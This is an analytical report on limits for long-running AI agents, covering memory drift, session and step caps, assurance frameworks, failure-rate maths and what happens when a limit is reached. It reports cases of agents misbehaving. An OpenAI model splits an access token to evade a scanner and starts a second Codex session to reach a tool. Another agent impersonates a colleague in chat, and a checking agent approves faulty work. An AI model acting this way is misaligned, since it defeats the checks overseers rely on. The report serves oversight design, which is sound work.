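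The company could restrict who may write to memory, for example by letting the agent record facts about a project but requiring a person to approve anything that works as a rule. A person would then have had to approve the refund habit, if the agent had written it down as a rule at all. Approval is less useful against tool drift, because a reviewer would see nothing wrong with a note that a user likes to skim novels. The system also has to preserve the source of each entry when it merges them, or the restriction will stop working after the first merge.

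Limiting each memory to one user, project or type of task deals with such notes more directly. An agent that never loads personal memories during professional work can't apply them there, and a medical assistant that loads only the current patient's notes can't quote another patient's. Jin and colleagues list memory scoping as a control against leaks between tasks. However, a lesson from one project doesn't reach the next, and somebody has to decide what each memory covers. For the overnight coding agent, one memory per project seems a sensible start.

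None of these limits shows that the agent still behaves as it did in its test, so the company also has to test it again. An opinion piece in Mint by a technology consultant and venture capitalist proposes holding back some of the agent's original tasks and grading it on them repeatedly. It also recommends storing the agent's mandate outside its memory, so that the mandate prevails if the two conflict. Al-Tawaha and colleagues' method suits the repeated grading well. The company would copy the current memory and run the same tasks with that copy, with the approved memory and with no memory. It would discard anything the agent tried to save, because later results would mean less if the agent could remember the test.

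When to retest should depend on how much the memory has changed, because a busy agent can rewrite its memory in a week and an idle one may leave it untouched for months. A company might retest whenever it replaces the model that maintains the memory and after every 20 new or altered entries, though nobody has established the right number. The service agent's failure shows that one entry can be enough to cause a problem, so new rules about money, access or deletion should be tested separately. The tests also need to be large, because an agent that passes 40 tasks without a violation could still have a true violation rate as high as 7% on such tasks, at 95% confidence.

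Between tests, the harness could check individual actions. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that examines the retrieved entries before the agent responds. It caught at least 97% of the violations in their two simulated offices, but its scores imply that about half or more of its alarms were false. For a few consequential tools, a company could use the comparison that Dabas and colleagues used to measure drift. The harness would have the model prepare the same call with and without memory. If a critical setting differed, the harness would leave the decision to a person. This roughly doubles the work of preparing those calls, and it would also stop the agent when its memory was right.

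## Where do current products and frameworks place these limits?

Most limits on how long an agent runs exist to save money or stop loops, and few are based on tests of how the agent behaves late in a session. Frameworks for approving agents cover tools and permissions more than duration. The framework that covers session limits in the most detail classes them as controls rather than conditions of operation, which affects what the company has to test.

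### Limits in use

The most common limit in agent toolkits is a cap on steps. In 2025, OpenAI's Agents SDK ended a run with an error after 10 turns by default. LangGraph stopped after 25 steps, but its standard agent loop counted the model's choice and the tool's action as separate steps, so the cap allowed about 12 cycles. LangGraph's documentation links this error mainly to infinite loops. The invented overnight agent, at 30 seconds a step, would reach OpenAI's cap in five minutes. A developer can raise either cap by changing one number, without evidence that the agent can manage a longer run.

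Services that host agents also limit how long sessions last. In 2025, Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore Runtime allowed sessions of up to eight hours and closed them after 15 idle minutes. Amazon advertised the eight hours as room for long jobs, not as a safety limit, and closing idle sessions mainly frees computing resources. Eight hours would fit 960 of the overnight agent's steps. Automatic compaction thresholds, such as Anthropic's default of 150,000 tokens, let a session continue instead of ending it.

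Limits meant to protect trust are usually narrower. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, includes case studies in which companies describe their own agents. In one, Cyber Sierra's TracyAI fills in security questionnaires, and two automatic reviewers check its output. The software ends the run if the output doesn't pass both reviews within three attempts. The stated aim is to reduce inaccurate answers. A low cap also makes sense because each new attempt starts with more rejected answers in the context.

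In Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, a user's approval to edit files lasts for one session, while approval to run a shell command is permanent for that project or command. Tencent wants meaningful oversight without tiring the user with requests. If a session never ends, an approval given at step 1 can still cover an edit at step 1,000. With shorter sessions, someone has to decide more often whether the agent should keep its permission.

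Terminal 3, a data privacy company, limits its payroll agent's authority to one monthly pay cycle. The human resources director issues a credential that specifies which records the agent may use and the most it may transfer, and secure hardware blocks anything outside those terms. This caps the damage if the agent becomes unreliable, but doesn't keep it reliable for the whole cycle. Other companies mention no limit on running time. Stability Solutions, which builds blockchain infrastructure, runs 26 agents around the clock. It describes extra controls on the data, conversations and configuration of an agent that deals with outsiders, but no limit on how long it runs.

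### Microsoft's caps on Bing Chat

Microsoft did set one early limit because its Bing chatbot's behaviour changed during long sessions. It began testing the chatbot with the public on 7 February 2023. On 15 February, it wrote on its blog that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or be provoked into unhelpful answers in the wrong tone, and that very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering. A day later, *The New York Times* published a two-hour conversation in which the chatbot told the columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife.

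On 17 February, Microsoft capped Bing chat at five turns per session and 50 turns per user per day, counting one question and its reply as a turn. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic, and Bing cleared the context. Microsoft said that most people found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

The five-turn session cap addressed the problem of long sessions by clearing the context well before the 15 questions at which Microsoft had seen trouble. The daily cap still allowed a user ten new sessions, so it could reduce exposure and computing costs but not make any of those sessions safer.

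Microsoft relaxed the caps within days, raising them to six turns a session and 60 a day on 21 February. By early June they stood at 30 and 300. The 30-turn session cap was six times the original and twice the length at which the company had first reported problems. Microsoft had changed the chatbot, for instance by letting users choose its tone, but it did not publish failure rates by turn to justify each increase. Outsiders therefore could not tell how much the chatbot had improved or how much more risk Microsoft had become willing to accept.

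Bing was also easier to stop than an agent, since ending a chat annoys the user but leaves no half-finished work behind.

### Session budgets in the Agent Reliability Profile

The Agent Reliability Profile, a working draft by Hsu and colleagues, places session limits in the control envelope, meaning the safeguards around the agent. The profile is a signed statement that an agent works reliably within an operating boundary, which is made up of the control envelope, the autonomy tier, the operational design domain (ODD) and the classes of action. The draft's ODD includes the use case, data, customers, jurisdiction and cost of failure.

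An appendix lists 55 controls. The 11 harness controls include session budgets "in steps, time, and spend", and the ten tool controls include time-boxed credentials, which stop working after a set period. The spend budget comes closest to limiting context fill, since a step with a fuller context usually costs more. None of the 55 controls covers compactions or persistent memory. The rules cover data retention and which data a session may reach, but not how much an agent may accumulate in its own notes.

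A session budget is also optional. The draft's example of a coding agent has no limit on session length, though the agent may only propose code, and a person must approve that code before it is merged. The agent's other controls are a token with minimal access to the repository and full logging.

Hsu and colleagues describe the control envelope as descriptive. The Profile records the safeguards an institution has chosen and tests whether they are real, but it leaves the choice to the institution and its regulators. A company could therefore declare a ten-hour limit and demonstrate that the harness stops the agent at ten hours, without showing that the agent is still reliable at hour nine. The draft's test scenarios include conflicting instructions, outdated data, network failures and slow human handovers. None of them tests the agent late in a long session, though a careful assessor could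 add one that does.

The changes that void a Profile under the draft include a new ODD, a more consequential class of action, the removal of a critical control, and a change to the model or harness that can alter tested behaviour. The draft does not list memory growth among them. A company could argue that the agent's notes are part of its harness, but that isn't in the draft. The record that identifies a deployment covers the model, harness, tools, credentials, environment and owner, but not the contents of memory.

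The Profile's expiry date would still limit how much memory could grow under one claim. In both of the draft's worked examples, the claim lasts for one month or until a material change, whichever comes first. The overnight agent could take 36,000 steps and add 30 nights of notes in that month. In a footnote, Hsu and colleagues suggest reversing the presumption, so that a Profile lapses after a set number of days unless somebody confirms it with fresh information. They also acknowledge that agentic systems drift continuously and that some risk remains between checks. They have circulated the draft for comment and could still add memory to the list.

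### An envelope without a clock

None of the five components in Tuan and Sanyal's Agent Operational Envelope is time, context or memory. Their method derives both the envelope and the tests from an ontology, a formal description of an industry's roles, rules and measures. A step limit could be added as a safety property, but it would be tested only if the ontology included it.

If a company wrote a 400-step limit into the ontology's rules, the method could test it by generating cases just below and just above the limit, as it does for other numerical thresholds, such as the $10,000 above which US banks must report a cash transaction. A $10,001 transaction takes one line to describe, but a test at step 401 requires an agent that has already taken 400 steps, so the company would have to run those steps or load a saved context from an earlier run.

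Tuan and Sanyal motivate their framework with a failure from a trial at a Vietnamese bank. An agent that screened new customers missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a faulty rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. The fault didn't depend on how long the agent had been running, so it would affect the first customer of the day as much as the last. Tests built from the bank's legal duties are a good way to find it.

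Tuan and Sanyal's framework requires an agent with more autonomy to face more test scenarios and reach a higher pass mark. They present this as a design requirement, not as something they derived or measured. A company could apply the same requirement to session length, so that approving a ten-hour run took more evidence than approving a 20-minute one.

### Singapore's framework

Under version 1.5 of Singapore's framework, which IMDA published in May 2026 and updated in June, organisations should consider limits on an agent's tools and systems, its autonomy and its area of impact. The framework proposes no cap on duration, steps or context. Its time limits apply mainly to authorisations, which should generally be "time- or session-bound" and which an agent should not be able to pass on. An agent can still run indefinitely if somebody keeps renewing its authorisations.

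The framework's risk assessment treats a task as more complex and more likely to go wrong if it requires more steps or more analysis at each step. The company assesses the task when choosing it, so the assessment doesn't account for how many steps the agent has already taken. A company could classify 30 short jobs as simple and then have one agent do all of them in a single session.

The framework treats persistent memory mainly as a risk to data. An agent with access to sensitive information is riskier if it can keep that information across sessions, and attackers may poison its memory. The framework also recommends limits on memory that several agents share. It does not require a new review when memory grows. Possible triggers for a review include model updates, changed tools, a changed business context, anomalous behaviour and degraded performance, so harmful notes in memory would trigger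 one only after they had visibly affected the agent's work.

IMDA's framework comes closest to a session limit in its advice on OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails. IMDA advises organisations to "avoid leaving the agent unsupervised for extended periods", but doesn't say how long that is. It also recommends that the system itself enforce human approval where possible, because an agent may bypass or forget a rule in its prompt, as Yue's apparently did.

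### Is session length a condition or a control?

Khlaaf's definition of an ODD and that of Hsu and colleagues imply different places for a session limit, though neither source discusses where one belongs. On the narrow view, an ODD describes the surroundings in which a system has to work. A car with worn brakes on a sunny motorway is within its ODD but unfit to drive, and the remedy is inspection and maintenance. On this view, a long session is likewise a state of the agent, so it belongs with health monitoring and controls. ISO's driving standard, which leaves conditions inside the vehicle to an annex, is close to this view.

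The narrow view also keeps the ODD manageable. Hsu and colleagues want two institutions that describe the same deployment to produce the same description, which is harder if an ODD may include anything that predicts failure. Also, a company can choose when a session ends, unlike the weather, and this is a reason to treat the session limit as a measure the company takes rather than a condition it encounters.

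On the broad view, an ODD is meant to define where the evidence applies. If an agent passes its tests at step 40 but fails them at step 1,000, a claim that it is reliable is false for part of the run unless it specifies the step count. Khlaaf supports this reading, since she wants an ODD to help developers understand the constraints under which a system stops behaving as intended. Her categories already cover the system itself, including the model's parameters, its source code and how people monitor and maintain it.

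The line between internal state and external conditions is also less clear for an agent than for a car. A web page is external when the agent opens it, but then stays in the agent's context for the next hundred steps. Menon and colleagues gave other models the history of a drifting agent, which was likewise both an internal state and an input from outside.

However, a stated bound has to be observable as well as predictive, which limits the broad view. A harness can count hours exactly, but hours are a poor measure of the context's condition. Uncorrected mistakes may matter far more, though a harness can't count the ones nobody has noticed. The number of compactions is a better candidate for a bound, at least for agents whose summaries tend to lose rules.

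### What the classification changes

Under the draft rules of Hsu and colleagues, a Profile's claim stops holding when an agent operates outside any of the four parts of its boundary, so a session limit is binding whichever part it is in. The tests differ between parts, though, and the table applies the rules to a limit of 400 steps.

| | Limit in the ODD | Limit among the controls |
|---|---|---|
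| Who sets it | Whoever defines the tested conditions | Whoever configures the harness |
| What a test has to establish | The agent works reliably under these conditions and stops when it leaves them | The budget exists and stops the run |
| What an overrun means | The agent has gone beyond its tested conditions | A safeguard has failed |
| Effect of raising it to 1,200 | A new ODD, which ordinarily voids the Profile | A weaker control, which can void or narrow the Profile |

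The difference matters most in testing. If the step limit is treated as a control, it passes when the harness cuts the agent off at step 400, even if the agent has been making mistakes since step 100. Treating it as part of the ODD means the tester should examine the agent's work across the whole range. The ODD also adds what the draft calls boundary detection, meaning that the agent should recognise when it has left its domain and then halt, refuse or escalate. For a step limit, the harness would have to count the steps.

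The quality of the evidence can also differ. The draft has three levels of assurance: an institution's own statement, its own tests, and tests by an independent assessor. Each part of the boundary gets its own level, and the lowest becomes the headline. An agent could have an independently tested ODD and a session budget that nobody outside the company has checked. The headline would account for the weaker evidence, but a customer who looked only at the ODD would miss it.

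The right response to an overrun depends on whether the safeguards worked. A robotaxi that meets fog outside its operational design domain (ODD) and pulls over safely has not malfunctioned, and it can drive again when the fog clears. Similarly, an agent that stops safely just after step 400 could start a new session. But if the harness was supposed to stop the agent at step 400 and the agent reached step 600, the company should find out why the budget failed before running the agent again, because it can't rely on the budget in the next session either.

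Hsu and colleagues make the deploying institution responsible for the limit. A named owner there must sign the whole Profile, and a vendor's certification isn't enough by itself. Where the limit appears still affects what the vendor has promised. If the vendor says its agent is designed for sessions of up to 400 steps, a customer who runs it for 1,200 has gone beyond the vendor's claim. If the vendor supplies only an adjustable budget, the customer has to find out what length is safe.

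In Khlaaf's proposed method for assessing risks, assessors consider every category of the ODD for each hazard, even if the category doesn't look like a risk. If session length were a category, someone assessing the deletion of a live database would have to consider whether deletion is more likely after several compactions, a question that a budget in a list of controls doesn't prompt.

A company can set these limits in more than one place. For example, it can state in the operational design domain that it has tested the agent for up to 400 steps, and set a budget in the harness that stops the agent before it reaches 400. Changing the 400-step figure requires new tests.

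### Memory as part of the system under test

Persistent memory fits neither place well, because it changes the agent between sessions. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found eight underlying assumptions that agents weaken. One is that test evidence stays current. An agent that retains state, they write, "is not the same test article from one week to the next", even if nobody has declared a change. They count memory as part of the agent, along with its tools and the loop that runs it.

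This is a problem for any approval that lapses only when somebody changes something, because the overnight agent would pass every check for changes while its notes kept accumulating. Richard and colleagues propose making narrower claims about what an agent can do, then continuing to monitor it and setting new baselines after deployment. Where no method can supply the evidence, they want someone assigned responsibility for the remaining uncertainty, and defined conditions under which the approval expires.

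A company that took this approach would record the version of the memory alongside the version of the model and treat a change to either as a change to the system. Applied literally, this rule would void the approval every night over a single new note, so the company would need a threshold for retesting. Until it sets one, a Profile that expires after a month at least means somebody has to review the agent by a set date.

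## How could a limit be chosen, and what should happen when it is reached?

A company that sets a limit has to decide whether it is meant to address exposure or ageing. It can address exposure by capping how much work piles up before a person looks at it, and ageing by capping how long a context grows before the harness clears it. The two purposes lead to different formulas, and both calculations below use invented numbers.

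### How long between human reviews?

Suppose an agent causes serious failures at a constant average rate of one per 100 hours, and the company accepts a 5% chance that at least one has happened by the time a person reviews the work. The chance of no failure in T hours is exp(−0.01T), and setting this equal to 0.95 gives T = −ln(0.95)/0.01, or about 5.1 hours. A ten-hour run has a 9.5% chance of at least one failure, so it would need a review about halfway through. The overnight agent in the earlier examples has a one in a thousand chance of a serious error at each step, so it would reach 5% after 51 steps, or about 25 minutes.

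With a review every 5.1 hours, a failure goes unnoticed for about 2.6 hours on average, half the interval, and less work builds on it. Restarting the agent that often without a review would provide neither benefit. The reviews don't make failures less frequent, so at 0.01 failures an hour, the company should still expect one for every ten nights of work.

This assumes that a review finds every failure. If each review has a 50% chance of finding a given failure, missed failures carry over to the next review, and the company has to halve the interval to 2.6 hours to keep the same 5% limit. In general, the company should multiply the interval by the share of failures that a review finds.

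To claim with 95% confidence that the rate of serious failures is no higher than 0.01 an hour, the company needs about 300 hours without one, or thirty ten-hour nights. After 100 such hours, it could claim only that the rate is no higher than 0.03 an hour, which shortens the interval to 1.7 hours.

### How long between resets?

Now suppose that the failures are ones the company can repair, and that the hazard rises steadily during a session, from a at the start to a + bt after t hours. A session of T hours then has aT + bT²/2 failures on average. If each failure costs c_f and each reset costs c_r, the average cost per hour is

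c_f × a + c_f × bT/2 + c_r/T

The first term does not depend on session length. The second, the cost of ageing, rises as the session gets longer, and the third, the cost of resetting, falls. The sum of the second and third is lowest where they are equal, at T = √(2c_r/(c_f × b)). If the hazard rises by 0.01 per hour every hour, and a reset costs a twentieth as much as a failure, the best session length is √(2 × 0.05/0.01) = √10, or about 3.2 hours. The table gives the hourly costs as a percentage of the cost of one failure, leaving out the constant first term.

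| Session length | Ageing | Resets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 h | 0.5% | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| 2 h | 1.0% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| 3.2 h | 1.6% | 1.6% | 3.2% |
| 5 h | 2.5% | 1.0% | 3.5% |
| 10 h | 5.0% | 0.5% | 5.5% |

Any session length from two to five hours works nearly as well as the best one, so a rough estimate of b is good enough. If b were a quarter as large, the best length would only double. If b is zero, ageing does no harm and there is no reason to reset.

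The formula is a special case of a standard result about maintaining machines. *Optimum Preventive Maintenance Policies* (Barlow and Hunter, 1960) calculates how often to service equipment so that it runs for the largest share of the time, and shows that the same solutions can minimise cost. *A Summary of Periodic Replacement with Minimal Repair at Failure* (Nakagawa, 1981) sets out the cost version, which engineers used for complex systems such as computers and aeroplanes. This version assumes that the failure rate rises with age, that a scheduled replacement makes the unit as good as new, that repairs in between leave its failure rate unchanged, and that repairs and replacements take negligible time.

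A company can find the best session length even if the failure rate doesn't rise in a straight line. It can keep a session going until failures in the next hour are likely to cost more than an average hour does, including resets. The expected cost of those failures is the current hourly failure rate multiplied by the cost of one failure.

### Where an agent differs from a machine

A reset rarely makes an agent as good as new, because its files and memory survive. Nakagawa also considers maintenance that sometimes fails. If one reset in five left the hazard unchanged, perhaps because the saved notes repeated a wrong diagnosis, the best interval between resets in the example would fall from 3.2 hours to 2.6. In another of his models, each service removes only part of the wear, so the unit eventually needs a full replacement. For an agent, that could mean restoring the approved copy of its memory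 after a set number of resets.

Repairing the damage may not return the hazard to its earlier level either, since the agent's mistake stays in its context and may lead to others. Some failures can't be repaired. A company can't take back a customer list that its agent has posted online, so it should block such actions or account for them when setting the review interval. If the rate of serious failures also rose with time, starting at 0.01 an hour and increasing by 0.01 every hour, the agent would reach the 5% limit after 2.4 hours instead of 5.1.

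### Measuring the hazard curve

To find out whether the hazard rises, the company has to let test runs continue past the limit it has in mind. If it stops every test at three hours, it can't learn what happens in the fourth hour.

At every step, the harness should record the clock time, number of steps, how full the context is, number of compactions and memory version. Wang, Wen and colleagues (*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 2026) also count the agents involved and the changes made to outside systems. They point out that failed attempts can turn a 20-operation task into an 80-operation one, so errors may lengthen a run as well as result from its length.

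These quantities rise together in a normal run, so the company has to vary them one at a time. It can add pauses between steps to increase the clock time, or start runs with the same context fill but after zero, four or twelve compactions. To isolate the effect of memory, it can compare the approved copy with the current one.

Some runs will stop before they fail, because the job is finished or the test ends. Statisticians call these runs censored, meaning the company knows that the agent lasted at least that long but not how much longer it would have lasted. Here is an invented set of 100 runs, in which every censored run stopped at the end of a two-hour period.

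| Period | Runs still going at the start | Failures | Stopped without failing | Chance of failure in this period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 h | 100 | 4 | 16 | 4% |
| 2–4 h | 80 | 4 | 26 | 5% |
| 4–6 h | 50 | 4 | 21 | 8% |
| 6–8 h | 25 | 4 | 21 | 16% |

The hazard quadrupled because each period had four failures while the number of runs at risk fell. Multiplying the chances of surviving each period gives the Kaplan–Meier estimate, a 30% chance of failing within eight hours. Dividing the 16 failures by all 100 runs would give 16%, which is right only if every run that stopped early without failing would have lasted eight hours. Leaving those runs out would give 43%.

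The estimate is reliable only if runs stop for reasons unrelated to their risk. If a supervisor ends a run because it looks bad, the company should record that separately or count it as a failure. Jobs that finish early may also be easier than those still running in hour seven. In that case the curve would rise because the remaining jobs are harder, so all test runs should use jobs of similar difficulty.

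*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) applied this method to 84,540 short runs by eight models. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take a small reward and end the run, or wait for a larger one. The study treated runs that reached the end as censored, and estimated the hazard at each step with a regression that included the experimental conditions. It reports that 6.2% of agents took the reward at the start and 17.6% took it at some point, so more than a third of the failures came at the beginning. An agent that failed in this pattern would do worse with frequent resets. But these figures pool models that behaved very differently, and some of the prompts told the agent to crave the reward, so the results are more useful as a demonstration of the method than as evidence about coding agents.

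The company should also date a failure from the original mistake, not from when someone noticed it. Wang, Wen and colleagues traced errors through 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In the 88 runs from their main source, the mistake typically occurred 18% of the way through, and the failure became visible a median of two thirds of a run later. If the company logged only when failures became visible, they would cluster late in the run and look like ageing, even if most of the mistakes came early.

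The early timing is partly a result of the study's rules, which were to find the earliest mistake that led to the failure. An AI model did the tracing, and the researchers had no measure of agreement between human annotators. When they compared the model's results with existing human labels of the decisive mistake, the two were within one step of each other in 59% of the runs.

### No further than the longest test

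A company that can't estimate a hazard curve can use a simpler rule and trust the agent for no longer than it has been tested. OpenAI recommends that evaluations reflect how long runs last in real use. The rule should apply to accumulated context and persistent memory as well as session length. For example, a 40-step test with no compactions and an empty memory only supports trusting the agent for up to 40 steps under those same conditions.

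The company still needs enough runs at the full length, but it can extend the limit gradually, with someone watching the longer runs. Five doublings would take the limit from 40 steps to 1,280, enough for the overnight job.

### Four ways to respond at the limit

| Response | What it achieves | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Hard stop | Prevents further errors | Can leave work in a harmful state |
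| Checkpoint and review | Can catch errors of any origin | Needs an available reviewer who notices them |
| Reset with the rules restated | Clears the context | Keeps errors in files, memory and the saved plan |
| Reduced permissions | Limits further damage while some work continues | Doesn't make the work any better |

A reset works only if the fault doesn't come back with the saved notes. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that returning the agent to its state just before the mistake would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the description of the task or a rule for when to stop, so the agent would have repeated it. The researchers did not rerun the agents to check. A new session that starts from the user's original request instead of the old plan might avoid some of these repeats, if the request was sound.

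The agent's own notes are a poor basis for the new session. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, tested notes that the model wrote for itself. Its *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that the notes sometimes paraphrased the task and left out important details, and that performance fell when Cognition relied on them instead of its own memory system. A safer handover would include the original instructions word for word, the pinned rules, and a list of completed actions from the harness's log. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that keeps the full log outside the context window, so the agent can look up events that a summary left out.

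The log also matters because a restored agent may repeat an action, such as a payment. Software normally prevents this by attaching a key to each request, so that the recipient can ignore a duplicate. But Wang, Wen and colleagues note that a language model writes the request again after a restart, and if the wording changes, the key may not match. So the harness should check its own record of completed payments before it lets the agent send another.

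Refreshing only the agent's view of its surroundings is a milder response than a reset. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, a 2026 study of recovery in agents, this rescued some tasks but harmed others. In the same study, a policy that chose when to refresh raised the success rate by three percentage points over 300 runs, and it helped most when the observations were badly out of date. The gain is small, but it supports refreshing when information is stale rather than on a fixed schedule.

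A human reviewer who finds that the agent is relying on a false belief should correct it in the context and the notes, or start a new session without it, before letting the agent continue. In 72% of the failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues examined, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent, tool or checker flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response fully corrected it. Typically, the agent made a new plan based on the same false belief.

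If no reviewer is available, the harness can reduce the agent's permissions until morning. Bui describes a planning mode in OpenDev in which the agent can only read. In that mode, the overnight agent could still check its work and prepare questions for the staff.

The harness can also adjust the limit to the conditions. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose an envelope that sets the agent's level of autonomy, its permitted actions, and how long it may run before a checkpoint. If conditions get worse, the system reduces autonomy, restricts actions, hands over to a person or enters a minimal risk condition. For example, a company might allow 400 steps for drafting code but only 40 for changing a live database. However, this is a position paper, and it lists as an open problem how to estimate the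 necessary probabilities from an agent's runs, whose steps depend on one another.

### When stopping is worse than continuing

Suppose the overnight agent has a hard limit of 400 steps. At step 300 it takes the company's online shop offline and starts moving the customer accounts to a new database, a job that needs 180 steps. The harness stops it at step 400, at 9:20 p.m., with 80 steps left. The shop stays offline until the staff arrive at 9 a.m. the next day.

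Finishing the move would have taken another 40 minutes and 80 steps. At one serious error per thousand steps, the risk of a serious error in that time was about 8%, so continuing would have been the better choice unless such an error did at least 13 times as much harm as the night's outage. Even if the session's age had doubled the risk at each step, an error would have had to do nearly seven times as much harm as the outage to justify stopping.

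The company could avoid this choice by preparing a way to reverse the move before it begins. If the old database stays complete and unchanged while the shop is closed, one tested command can reopen the shop on it. The harness can run that command, so recovery doesn't depend on a model the company no longer trusts. The harness should also refuse to start a 180-step job when only 100 steps remain before the limit.

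Once the shop has reopened with the new database and taken orders, going back to the old one would lose those orders, so fixing the new database may be safer. The minimal risk condition therefore changes during the job, and the company has to define it for each stage.

For an agent, a minimal risk condition should include at least these things:

- Outside systems are consistent and people can use them.
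- No subagent or scheduled job is still running.
- The agent can no longer change anything.
- The log shows which actions took effect.
- A responsible person knows that the agent has stopped.

An agent can be inactive without meeting these conditions. In a simulated software company described by Wang, Wen and colleagues, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed the chat account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. When the run ended after 22 minutes, the account still had the wrong name, and restoring the agent's own state would not have corrected it.

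### Agents that rush near the limit

Advance warning gives an agent time to reach a safe state, but it may also make the agent hurry and work carelessly. Cognition found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it seemed to expect its context window to fill soon, a behaviour Cognition called "context anxiety". This happened even with plenty of room left, because the model consistently underestimated how many tokens remained.

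Instructions at the start of the prompt weren't enough to stop the behaviour, so Cognition repeated them at the end. It had more success when it turned on the model's million-token window but had the harness cap use at 200,000 tokens. The model then behaved as if it had ample space.

A company could apply the same idea to steps by keeping the count in the harness and telling the agent only when the limit is close. The message could then give a specific instruction, such as to finish the current file and start nothing new. Cognition published no failure rates, and its observation is about context space, so an agent might react differently to a limit on time or steps. The company should test its agent with the warning in place, because the agent will also receive it in real use.

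### Limits that the next model makes obsolete

Anthropic also saw Sonnet 4.5 finish work too early, and found that compaction alone did not solve the problem. Its engineers added resets, which helped but made each run slower, more complex and more expensive. The next model they tried, Claude Opus 4.5, largely stopped finishing early, and the resets had become ["dead weight"|S11].

The company that kept them would have paid for a problem its agent no longer had.

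An outdated limit can also be too high. For example, a context limit carried over from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 could have been. A company should therefore record which model and harness it used to measure each limit, and measure again when either changes.

Anthropic first made radical cuts to simplify its harness, but performance fell and the engineers could not tell which parts had mattered. They then removed one part at a time. A company could also test its limits one at a time, for example by running the new model with and without resets while keeping the review interval the same.

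Trust can grow quickly from one model to the next. Anthropic's customer story *Working at the frontier* claims in its title that Cognition trusts Claude Fable 5 to work through the night. The story is marketing, so another company would need to run its own overnight tests before doing the same.

### Work handed to subagents

A step limit can miss most of the work if the agent delegates. *OptiMAS* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which each agent has a capped number of steps, and handing a task to a subagent is a single tool call. Suppose an agent uses all 400 of its allowed steps, including 30 to call subagents that take 40 steps each. The agent and its subagents take 1,600 steps in total, but the main agent's counter shows 400.

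This need not be deliberate evasion, since delegation is a normal way to organise work. Delegation can reduce ageing, because each subagent in OpenDev starts with a fresh context, according to Bui, but it doesn't reduce exposure. The company should therefore apply context limits to each agent separately and count steps towards the review interval across all of them. OpenDev doesn't save its subagents' messages, so a company using a similar design would need a separate log for the reviewer.

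A capable agent may start other agents in ways that the harness's designers didn't expect. OpenAI reports that its long-running model launched a second session of Codex, the company's coding agent, to reach a tool that it could have used with fewer privileges. A step counter in the first session might miss steps taken in the second. Credentials that expire at the limit are harder to get around, as long as every session depends on them and no agent can renew them.

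### Checking steps instead of counting them

Good checks by the harness allow longer runs, and if it could check every action, a company might not need to limit the length of a run. If the checks stopped 80% of serious failures, the failure rate in the first calculation would fall from 0.01 to 0.002 an hour, and the review interval would rise from 5.1 hours to about 26.

Anthropic tried having a separate agent check each stage of a project. The agent clicked through the program like a user and failed the stage if any score fell below a threshold. At first, it often found real faults but then justified approving the work anyway, and making it stricter took several rounds of tuning. In one comparison, the full system produced a working game where a single agent had produced a broken one, but it cost over 20 times as much. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic moved the check to the end of the run, which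 is cheaper but means that a mistake in the first hour of an overnight job could affect everything after it.

Checks on single actions can also miss a harmful sequence. When a scanner blocked OpenAI's model from using an access token, the model split the token in two and rejoined the pieces when the program ran, so the whole token never appeared in what the scanner checked. OpenAI's monitor therefore examines the entire run. But if the monitor is a language model, a long run fills its context too, and the company has to test how well the monitor works at that length.

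A check for forbidden actions would also have missed the agent that was waiting for Alex Turner. Waiting for a reply is harmless, so each of the 81 turns would have passed. A limit on turns without progress would have stopped the agent much sooner.
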